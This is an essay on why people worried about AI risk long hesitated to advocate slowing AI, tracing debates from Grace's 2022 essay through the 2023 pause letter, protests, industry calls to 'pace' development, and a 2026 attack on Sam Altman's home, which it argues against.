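The most direct testimony that thoughts of Luddites and terrorists put people off slowing AI comes from Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022). She wrote that people who appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". She added that the idea of slowing down AGI makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism rather than something dull, such as lobbying companies to agree on when to hold back a model. She thought they understandably drop the idea as soon as they can.

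Katja Grace worked at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. She used "slowing down AI" to mean making AI progress slower in general, moving people and money from dangerous work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. People around her discussed versions of this under other names, such as "differential progress". She suspected that the plain phrase made them uncomfortable, but conceded that this might be unfair.

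### Two reasons out of eighteen

Grace's essay lists eighteen reasons for not trying to slow AI. Three came from the blogger Scott Alexander, and seven were other opinions she had heard. The remarks about Luddism and terrorism are two of the last eight, which she thought were less altruistic, sillier or harder to endorse.

Two more of the eight are related to them: an assumption that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard-of, and a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. The other four have little to do with Luddites or terrorists. Some people hoped AI would come soon enough to save their own lives, some found building minds too interesting to oppose, and some disliked getting in the way of other people's work. Grace also saw a habit of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all.

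She introduced the eight as things that had "come up at least once" in conversation or that "seem to be going on". Some are reports and others are guesses, and she did not mark which. She later wrote "I posit" before claiming that people's central image of slowing AI is sometimes terrorism, so that claim looks like a guess. She thought that at other times they imagined an implausibly utopian global agreement, which would put them off for a different reason.

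### Races and friendships

In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), the audio version of an essay, Alexander asked his audience to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community" that went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at the two biggest AI developers, DeepMind and OpenAI. He then set out the case for being more hostile. People might glare a little at a friend who took a job making AI more powerful, or push for regulation, which had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States. He evidently thought that even a proposal as mild as glaring at friends needed a disclaimer, and said he meant "nothing violent or illegal", because violence would immediately lose the cause all its support.

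Alexander also gave three reasons against the idea, summarised by Grace, that did not depend on a fear of being called a Luddite or a terrorist. Two were More's objections to Joy applied to AI: only the more careful companies, mostly American, would slow down, and the whole world was very unlikely to agree. The third was that campaigning would betray AI developers, who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helped ensure that their companies took safety seriously.

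Grace answered the argument about races with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds, he takes everything the other has, ten units. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace changed the game by adding a chance that any building at all destroys everything both players own. With a 50 percent chance of destruction, a player can expect these results:

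| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, the better choice depends on what each player expects the other to do, so talking to the other player may be more useful than moving fast.

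As Grace admits, the numbers are invented, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the cost of the research. If each player lost 200 units from destruction, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of a little over 4 percent. The median machine learning researcher in a survey she cites put the risk of extinction at 5 to 10 percent. But even with the larger loss, a player who is sure that the other will build should still build at any risk below 90 percent. People who opposed a slowdown because they expected China or a careless company to carry on therefore had a serious reason that Grace's game does not refute.

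On coordination, Grace pointed out that people everywhere avoid eating sand without any treaty, because eating it is in nobody's interest. She argued that if everyone understood that AI was likely to kill its makers too, good information might be enough to stop them. This would work only on developers who share that belief, and not on those who expect to become rich and think the danger is small.

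### A taboo that its discoverer took back

Grace agreed with lc, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, that the subject was a quasi-taboo. In April 2022 lc had compared the problem of AI to the one Israel faces with Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds defences against missiles, but it also tries to delay the programme with sanctions, sabotage and attempts to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. In lc's view, people who expected AI to kill everyone, and had little hope of making it safe, should likewise have been trying to persuade researchers at DeepMind to stop. They hardly tried, and lc had learned informally that the idea itself was quasi-taboo.

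To show that it could be done politely, lc described visiting the online chat of EleutherAI, a non-profit that released large language models for anyone to use. Many members already accepted the arguments about the danger. After about an hour, some admitted that publishing one piece of their research had been a mistake. The group later did some of the safety research it had talked about, though lc could not be sure the conversation was the cause.

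Several readers denied that there was any taboo. One had been discussing the idea for five years, and wrote that disagreeing with an idea does not make it taboo. Another felt no inhibition and was surprised that anyone did. lc then withdrew the word "taboo" and claimed only to have met "a lot of weird resistance". But other readers recognised what lc had first described. One felt an inhibition that was hard to put into words, similar to what they had felt when a shop assistant asked about their large purchase of tinned food early in the Covid pandemic. Another noticed that many readers seemed to agree with lc, and wondered whether the earlier consensus against the idea had been partly for show.

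One reader had argued against slowing AI for years because it seemed wiser to win over the experts before calling for bans, not because the idea was embarrassing. The reader reasoned that governments had barely limited fossil fuels even though climate scientists agreed about the harm, while the only acknowledged AI experts worked in the industry. The reader had since changed sides, partly because powerful AI now seemed likely by about 2030 instead of 2040.

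Twenty-two years after Joy's essay, a proposal to talk researchers out of their work could still remind people of Kaczynski and the Luddites. In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that lc had independently reached some of the conclusions in the Unabomber's manifesto. Another remarked that LessWrong's position was apparently that of "AI Luddites", and someone asked readers not to physically harm AI researchers. lc had recommended nonviolent resistance but had chosen an unfortunate comparison, since Israel is alleged to have killed Iranian nuclear scientists. One reader pointed out that nonviolence is not the first thing the comparison brings to mind.

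None of this seems to have done lc much harm. The post eventually received nearly 650 points from readers' votes, a high score on LessWrong. But lc's pseudonym gave some protection, as the pseudonym Borlaug would have to the member whose *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* proposed delaying AI by deliberately overregulating it. Pseudonyms are common on LessWrong, so their use here is weak evidence of fear, and Grace published her essay under her own name.

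### Grace's replies

Grace countered the idea that restraint is radical by listing valuable technologies that people had slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, researchers organised a moratorium on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on guidelines that ruled some of them out. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies, though no treaty obliged it to punish him.

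The list shows that restraint is common and that countries sometimes arrive at it separately, but not that it is wise. An admirer of technology could read the strep A case as an argument against ever giving regulators such power, and Grace herself says the caution was probably excessive in some cases. Most of her examples are particular products or procedures, so they do not contradict Sotala and Yampolskiy, who knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. Grace's argument did not require giving up a technology for good, since she thought even a couple of years' delay might be worth having.

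She also argued that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin's development was delayed eleven years without anyone opposing it, so a technology with determined opponents might be delayed longer. But AI in 2022 differed in that large companies were already spending heavily on it.

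Grace listed many lawful ways to slow AI under the heading "Restraint is not terrorism, usually". Researchers can decline to work on it, or persuade colleagues, funders and chip makers to stop. Campaigners can go on television, write science fiction about the danger, or produce demonstrations that frighten people. Companies can publish less of their research, and governments can restrict the supply of computing power. She took one example from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in the 1940s helped arrange for scientists to withhold nuclear results that might have helped Germany. Scientists could send a paper to a journal to establish who had made the discovery first, and ask the journal to delay printing it.

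Grace answered the charge of Luddism by arguing that people who love technology should love the good technologies and avoid the terrible ones. She wrote that for someone who thinks AGI is very likely to destroy the world, leaving it out of a technological utopia is "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste there". This is a good answer to anyone who uses "Luddite" to mean an opponent of technology in general. The comparison fits less well for someone who puts the danger at 5 percent and expects AI to cure diseases, because radioactive toothpaste has no such benefits. The argument also may not have comforted the people Grace had in mind, who found it painful to be *superficially* on the side of Luddism and so may already have known that the resemblance was only superficial.

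### Allies with other aims

Four days after Grace's essay, Barnett (2022) raised the opposite worry on LessWrong in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, that opponents of AI would be too ready to join forces with Luddites. Digital artists had just staged a mass protest on ArtStation against AI-generated pictures, and some were raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Barnett reported that some of his friends wanted to support the artists simply to slow AI down, though they did not share the artists' cause.

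Barnett, whom Grace had thanked for discussing her arguments, sympathised with many of them. He saw nothing wrong with agreeing that AI should be delayed while disagreeing about why. But he thought that working for the artists' own policies might be mildly dishonest and would probably do harm. AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms. If a law blocks only one of these, the others keep improving, and progress might be sudden and dangerous once the restriction ends. The restriction also affects what kind of AI people end up with. If copyright law limited companies to out-of-copyright works, their models might resemble a person from 95 years ago, and safety researchers might be unable to get data they needed. A bad law might also be hard to replace with a better one.

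Grace, by contrast, had argued that even ignorant regulation should slow AI, because people need to understand something to make it work well but need hardly any understanding to get in its way. Both views can be right, because a clumsy law might slow AI and also make it less safe. Which effect matters more depends partly on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Barnett accepted that it would be "desperate, but sensible" to help vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed laws if dangerous AI was less than five years away.

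A commenter called scasper replied that nobody had actually proposed adopting the artists' whole programme. He also thought Barnett should have asked whether a law hampers safety research more than it hampers dangerous research. Barnett had described harm to safety research without making that comparison. Another reader, Jsevillamol, went through the artists' likely demands one by one, which is a more useful way to judge an alliance than asking whether the allies are Luddites. Labelling AI-generated content seemed to him slightly good for safety. He was undecided about requiring consent for training data, removing copyright protection from AI images, and pressing social media sites to show fewer of them.

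The word "neo-luddite" in Barnett's title also drew complaints. The commenter c.trout said that the artists wanted AI companies to ask permission or pay, not to stop using pictures altogether, and that the word suggested an irrational fear of all technology. But c.trout was willing to adopt the name, as Glendinning and Sale had. David Manheim objected that the post encouraged people to condemn collaboration with the enemy without saying which kinds were wrong. Barnett answered that he was not asking anyone to avoid associating with neo-Luddites. He gave funding the artists' lobbying group as an example of what he opposed, and restored the word "slightly" to his title. His objection was therefore mainly to bad laws, although calling the artists neo-Luddites made it look as if he also objected to associating with them.

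The argument continued for years. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a film setting off a panic in which the United States shuts down its AI companies but cannot stop research everywhere else. On the other side, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in 2026 that the field may be able to achieve its goals only by broadening its base, including to people with other complaints about AI.

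### Discomfort, reputation and violence

An association with Luddites or terrorists can discourage people in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. They may become uncomfortable with their own thoughts, lose the respect of AI researchers, or fear that somebody will take their words as a reason for violence.

Someone who has admired technology all his life may stop thinking about an idea because it puts him in agreement with people he has always opposed, even if no one else would know. Both of Grace's remarks are mainly about this private discomfort. In her account, people drop the thought of terrorism because it is unpleasant to dwell on, and she does not mention any fear of inciting it. This discomfort could explain why people who were happy to discuss godlike machines in public seldom examined the case for delay.

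As further evidence, Grace described a "can't do attitude". A friend who does not want to go to the beach will mention a parcel that is due, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing, raising a new problem each time the last is solved. She saw the same behaviour in conversations about slowing AI, whereas the enormous difficulties of making AI safe only inspired people to work harder. If she was right, many of the stated reasons for not slowing AI were not the real ones. But the behaviour does not show that people dreaded seeing themselves as Luddites, because people who badly wanted AI would have behaved the same way.

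In a passage that Grace quotes, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that trying to slow AI by regulation would fail, because everyone likes the jobs and cures that research brings. He also predicted that it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". In his reply to lc, he imagined an activist asking a researcher to join in "opposing knowledge and progress". The researcher tells the activist to go away and is less willing to listen to better arguments later.

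Byrnes would have liked leading researchers to stop, at least until safety research had advanced, and wrote that he might wish for this if he had a magic wand. But he advised against asking them directly and recommended patient, good-faith argument instead. He is a real example of someone who wanted a halt but didn't demand one because of how others would react. However, "Luddites" is only one of four insults on his list, and he would have given the same advice if the word did not exist. Like Alexander, he was worried about losing the cooperation of the people who build AI.

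In some places, safety advocates were already poorly regarded. A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, who had started out in the AI laboratory of a large technology company, recalled that colleagues there found it distracting and rude to bring up AGI safety at all. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, academics long regarded the subject as very fringe, or its advocates as something like religious recruiters. People who already seemed eccentric had reason not to also call for a ban. When one LessWrong member told a historian about the danger, the historian, an outsider who found the idea of a ban perfectly natural, immediately asked whether AI should be banned. The member thought so, but said that this view made him "a crank amongst cranks".

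Grace accepted that AI researchers might punish safety advocates for asking them to slow down, but objected to calling such a request a betrayal. She wrote that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, and that many of them worried about the danger themselves. Even if the safety community had to stay on good terms with researchers, she argued, millions of other people did not and could campaign instead. This is a strong reply to Byrnes, though researchers might not have distinguished safety advocates from the campaigners they had inspired. *Agrippa's Shortform*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about ostracising people who make AI more powerful, included the worry that these people greatly outnumbered the safety community and might turn against it.

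Worry about respectability has also persisted, even though people now talk about slowing AI. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, complained that most AI policy organisations still cared too much about it. In his view, they acted as if lawmakers needed persuading, when most lawmakers had never heard of the danger. Alfour has an interest in this diagnosis because he devised a campaign that takes the warning directly to institutions.

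Fear of violence is different because it can reflect concern for the victims as well as for one's own reputation. Byrnes's second reason against sabotaging AI research was a version of this fear. He thought the kind of people attracted to sabotaging enemies had essentially nothing in common with the kind of people his movement needed.

In the replies to Barnett, a member called Dzoldzaya argued that safety advocates were too few to choose the laws they wanted and should work with newly unemployed artists. Richard Kennaway responded by bringing up another post, in which Dzoldzaya had considered whether deliberately causing the collapse of society, even by killing most of humanity, might delay AI. Dzoldzaya replied that the post had called this probably a bad idea, and that using it to discredit an unrelated comment was bad form. Kennaway's reply to the case for alliances was guilt by association,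 but he had good reason to be alarmed that someone in the same community was weighing such a thing at all. People who saw the exchange could reasonably conclude that talk of delaying AI whatever the harm needed care.

### How far the recollections reach

Nearly all of this testimony comes from one community, and many of its members knew one another. Grace called her view of it a "one-person window" and thought that people in Washington, or in other conversations in Berkeley, might have had different experiences. No one asked a representative sample of people who worried about AI why they had not called for a halt.

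Some of the evidence was written at the time, which makes it better than recollection. The remarks about the Unabomber and AI Luddites were immediate reactions to lc's post, and Byrnes was giving his current advice. They show that people made these associations in 2022 and that at least one serious researcher let the expected reaction guide his recommendations, but not how many people felt the same.

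The silence also ended quickly once a few people spoke up. Grace thanked 28 people for discussion or encouragement, including the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and several well-known safety researchers. She had the impression that people moved towards her view when she argued with them. A deep fear of disgrace would probably have been harder to argue away, though she may have talked mostly to people already half convinced.

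In a later LessWrong review of the essay, one member guessed that it had been very influential. The reviewer recalled a large shift in strategy around the time it appeared, after which slowing down AI became a much more common goal. It is hard to credit the essay alone, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and within months an open letter calling for a pause had made the subject familiar to the public. People may have changed their minds because AI suddenly looked powerful and close.

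Another reviewer remembered telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would help if people found it embarrassing to make AI more powerful. As far as the reviewer could recall, Yudkowsky answered that human psychology did not work that way. The reviewer had come to disagree, because people do find it embarrassing to genetically engineer humans, which they might easily have considered exciting. On this view, building AI could become embarrassing, just as opposing it can be.

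The reviewer who thought Grace's essay very influential had hesitated over an early draft and still had mixed feelings. The reviewer wrote that technological progress had been the main cause of humanity's success, so there should be a heavy presumption against stopping almost any of it. But the arguments that won the most support for slowing AI were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the decline of traditional romance, and anyone who accepted them would have to oppose a great deal of other technology too. The reviewer was tempted to join forces with the people who made these arguments, and feared gradually becoming a Luddite more than being mistaken for one.

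## Public campaigns since 2023 and the violence of 2026

Byrnes and others had feared that open campaigning would lose them the respect of AI researchers or attract violent people. Some people who worried about AI have campaigned openly since March 2023, so these fears can be compared with what happened.

### A six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

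In 2015 Russell and Tegmark had answered the Luddite Award by denying that they wanted to slow AI research. Now Tegmark's institute was organising a request to slow some of it, and Russell had signed. The signers were still careful to say that they wanted to pause only the race towards larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. They hoped for "a long AI summer" and pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. Unlike Joy's proposal, their request set a minimum length for the pause and a target that a company could recognise.

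Critics still accused the signers of Luddism, though often without using the word. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the prize with Bengio, joked that it was 1440 and the Catholic Church had called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. The joke implied that the signers wanted to keep knowledge from ordinary people. That criticism would have been fair to make of Joy, who did want to keep some knowledge from people, but the signers were content to leave GPT-4 and earlier models in public use.

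Other critics complained of nearly the opposite. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, thought the letter exaggerated the powers of AI and so helped to advertise it, while drawing attention away from the harm companies were already doing with it. Musk was also setting up his own AI company, so it was easy to suspect that he wanted his rivals to slow down while he caught up. The early writers on AI risk, who had worried about looking like enemies of technology, had not expected to be accused of promoting it.

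No laboratory announced a pause, but Bengio's and Russell's reputations survived. In May, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement proposed no particular policy, so it was much easier to sign than the letter. Still, after the heads of the three leading laboratories signed it, nobody could plausibly say that only people who hated technology worried about extinction.

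### Yudkowsky in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, because he thought it asked for too little. A week after it appeared, Yudkowsky (2023) published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would track every specialised chip sold. He wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if it belonged to a country outside the agreement, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war. He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

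In 2001 and again in 2006 he had dismissed a halt as unworkable. By 2023 the most capable models needed thousands of advanced chips in large buildings, so he no longer thought a halt would require policing every basement. He had also lost his hope that a small, careful team would build a friendly AI first. He had changed his mind about the facts, and nothing in the article suggests that he had long supported a halt but been afraid to say so.

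At a White House briefing the next day, a reporter read out Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people in the room laughed. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that believers in AI risk were asking for restrictions ranging from a ban on development to airstrikes and nuclear war, and that their precautions might require a great deal of violence and death.

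Yudkowsky replied that he had described how states would enforce an agreement, with conventional weapons and as a last resort, and that he was not asking individuals to attack anyone. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons, though he did want nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear war. Andreessen could reasonably have objected that bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might kill far more people than it saved. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Even if it does succeed, it does not make Yudkowsky a terrorist, just as navies that enforce a treaty against smuggling plutonium are not terrorists.

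Bostrom had proposed much the same thing for nanotechnology in 2002, but he was writing for scholars about machines nobody had built, and the public took little notice. Yudkowsky's article appeared in a mass-market magazine and concerned machines that millions of people were using. His readers remembered the airstrike and mostly forgot the treaty, much as Joy's readers had remembered Kaczynski.

Yudkowsky suffered less for the article than one might have expected. That September TIME put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a bestseller on the same theme, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But he had been a prominent eccentric for twenty years, so his experience is weak evidence of what the same article would have done to a junior researcher at a university.

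### Marches and blockades

Within two months of the letter and the article, people were also protesting in the street. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in spring 2023, lobbies politicians for an international treaty and holds legal demonstrations. It asks attendees to commit to nonviolence.

Another group, Stop AI, went further and used civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and accepting the penalty. Its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and let the police arrest them. People can reasonably object to the inconvenience of a blockade, but it doesn't harm them or their property. The original Luddites went beyond this by breaking machines. Attacking people is different from both, and supporting one of these tactics does not imply supporting the next. The term "anti-AI activism" can cover all of them, so it is as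 imprecise as "Luddite".

Stop AI had to enforce these distinctions on one of its own founders. In November 2025 the group announced that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It said it feared he might get a weapon and use it against people who worked on AI. It had warned the police and AI companies, and OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside for the afternoon. The episode supports the old worry that a campaign might attract or produce dangerous people, but it also shows members reporting one of their own to the authorities.

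### Restraint becomes ordinary politics

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Some researchers may well have come to see safety advocates as enemies or Luddites, as Byrnes had predicted, but many people in the industry were now asking for something similar to what the advocates wanted.

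Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. In November Amodei (2026), who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposals, frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block a dangerous training run. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

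This is a version of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Amodei asks developers to give up putting a new model straight to work on its successor, whereas in 2000 neither Joy nor Kurzweil had named any specific practice in AI research to give up. The restraint lasts a few months, while Joy's had no end. The employees and Amodei also chose a mild word, "pace". People can pace a technology they love, but "relinquish" sounds like a loss, and "pause" was by then the protesters' slogan. They may have chosen "pace" because it describes the policy best, but it would also be a natural choice for people who still did not want to be mistaken for opponents of AI.

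David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. The charge deserves an answer, because large companies can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than small ones. But it accuses Amodei of greed, not fear. His opponents cannot easily say that the head of Anthropic is afraid of machines, so they had to find a different motive, as Musk's opponents had in 2023.

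The public was ahead of the companies in wanting AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. People may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills, without supporting a moratorium or having any opinion about extinction. Still, when eight times as many Americans think AI is developing too fast as too slowly, it is hard to portray people who want slower progress as cranks.

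### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Prosecutors allege that less than an hour later he tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who worked part-time in a pizzeria and attended a community college. The attack injured nobody, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). An FBI official called it "planned, targeted and extremely serious".

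Prosecutors say that the defendant travelled to California to kill Altman, carrying a document he had written. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) states that the document argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and invited others to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. The defendant had also e-mailed a version to his former college that day. According to court filings described in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, he had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction".

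Moreno-Gama resembles Kaczynski, who also attacked people in computing and explained himself in writing, but their stated aims differ. Kaczynski opposed industrial society as a whole, while officials say Moreno-Gama objected to AI and the people who build and finance it. His alleged motive is therefore closer to the campaigners' concerns than Kaczynski's was, which makes the case more awkward for them.

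His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, described him as a kind, hard-working person who had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and attributed his actions to a mental health crisis. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. If Ward is right about the advocacy, he had begun with the kind of action that campaigners recommend. His case could be read as one of radical ideas leading to violence, or of a young man with peaceful opinions becoming ill.

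The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, rejected the second reading. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that she said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes Ward accusing the prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case to win a billionaire's support. Both lawyers are trying to win a case, and a person can be mentally ill and still act on strongly held beliefs.

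California charged him with eight offences, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, which together carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added two charges, for attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials. AP's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that a judge ordered him held without bail at the first state hearing, on 14 April. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

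At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which sends some defendants to treatment instead of trial. His lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. Ward said the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The charges and the official account of his motives remain allegations.

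### Threats, and a company that watches activists

Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's offices and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based partly on police records, described the incident as part of a surge in violent language and threats. The San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Executives at large and small companies were reconsidering their security and how they talked about their products.

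Not all of the threats seem to come from fear of extinction. Ellis and colleagues report that in April a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened the children of its employees, as "punishment" for what he said was a theft. The man in the lobby presented himself as passing on a warning. A count of "anti-AI threats" would group both men with people who believe that AI will end the world. But campaigners who stopped talking about extinction would have no reason to expect either man to behave differently.

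Companies have good reason to protect their staff, but a security department can lose sight of the difference between a protester and an attacker. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, published by the news site Cybernews, that Anthropic was building such a system and listed activism as a "global threat". It is prudent to know that a march will pass the office on Tuesday, but keeping files on the marchers would be a different matter and would mainly harm peaceful people, since someone planning an attack has every reason to stay away from marches.

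If the report is right, open campaigning can lead a company doing AI research to want to keep watch on its opponents. The early writers on AI risk did not discuss this possibility, though More and others objected in 2000 that relinquishment would require the authorities to spy on researchers.

### What researchers of extremism find

On 9 November 2026, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) published Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*. Abrams calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism and separates two forms of it. In one, opposing technology is the main aim, and extremists want to destroy either the industrial system or one kind of technology, such as AI. In the other, hostility to technology is a theme within a movement that has other aims. The researcher Mauro Lubrano has found such hostility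 among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who disagree about much else but all see technology as a "mega-machine" in which every part depends on the others.

Kaczynski also held that picture, and anyone who wants a treaty on large AI models has to reject it, as Joy had to. The pause letter and Amodei's proposals both assume that people can stop at a chosen place. On this point, the campaigners differ from the mega-machine extremists as much as the AI companies do, but only their choice of means distinguishes them from someone who wants to destroy only AI.

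GNET also cites a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the best evidence in the debate for the view that frightening people is dangerous, but it is only a correlation. Fear of technology may make people more willing to support violence, or people who distrust institutions in general may be more likely both to fear AI and to approve of violence. Far more people tell pollsters that violence can be justified than ever commit it.

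One attack reveals little about the people who share the attacker's opinion. If 64 percent of American adults, or roughly 170 million people, think AI is moving too fast, and one in ten million of them turned violent because of that belief, there would be 17 attackers. That would be enough to terrify the industry, even though the rest of the 170 million had harmed nobody. Campaigners still have a reason to choose their words carefully, because a message that raised the proportion to two in ten million would double the number of attackers without visibly changing the typical supporter.

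It is less clear what they should avoid saying. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reported for The National that some experts blame the optimists, because talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. This is plausible. A person who believes that something terrible is coming, and who hears from the people in charge that nobody can stop it, has no lawful option that seems worth taking.

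Like technology companies, people who worried about AI, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, told their readers for years that it was unstoppable. They drew the mild conclusion that careful people should hurry. But if believing AI is inevitable makes people desperate, telling them that it may kill everyone and that no government can prevent it is more dangerous than asking them to write to their representatives. Campaigners can make the same mistake if they describe the catastrophe at length but barely mention the remedy.

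### Law and private violence

People can believe that AI is very dangerous and still oppose private violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with a line from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who said that every tax is ultimately enforced with a gun, since people who refuse to pay are fined, then jailed, then shot if they try to escape. The writer, an old-school libertarian, first took this to mean that all government rests on violence. The writer still thinks so, but now sees an important distinction between two "shapes" of violence, though other libertarians are expected to dismiss it. The essay concludes that only law can prevent extinction from AI.

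Lawful force differs from a firebombing because a law tells people in advance what will bring force against them, and they can avoid it by obeying. Most do, so the state seldom has to use force. A man with a firebomb gives his victim no such choice. He has also appointed himself judge, and if he may do so, then so may anyone with a different theory about who is destroying the world. Yudkowsky's airstrike would count as lawful force in this sense, provided that the countries concerned have announced the rule beforehand, though a country that never signed the treaty could fairly reply that it never consented.

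Private violence would also fail on the campaigners' own premises. They believe that any single developer could build a fatal machine, so every developer has to stop. Killing one executive would not achieve that, because the company would appoint another and its rivals would carry on. It would also give governments a new reason to regard people who warn about AI as a threat. Even someone who thought an emergency could justify setting aside ordinary moral rules would have to explain how a murder brings a worldwide agreement closer.

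Someone in the middle of a psychosis may not follow this argument, and someone who has decided that agreement is impossible may think he has nothing to lose. But the argument does answer the charge that anyone who sincerely believed AI might kill everyone would take up arms, because people who make that charge assume that violence would help.

### Judging the earlier caution

Alexander wrote in 2022 that violence would immediately lose the cause all its support. Less than four months after the attack on Altman's home, more than 1,100 people in the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Altman himself backed a call to slow down. Alexander's prediction was therefore wrong as he stated it. The attack may still have slowed the growth of support, but the AP-NORC poll cannot settle this because it provides only one measurement, taken afterward.

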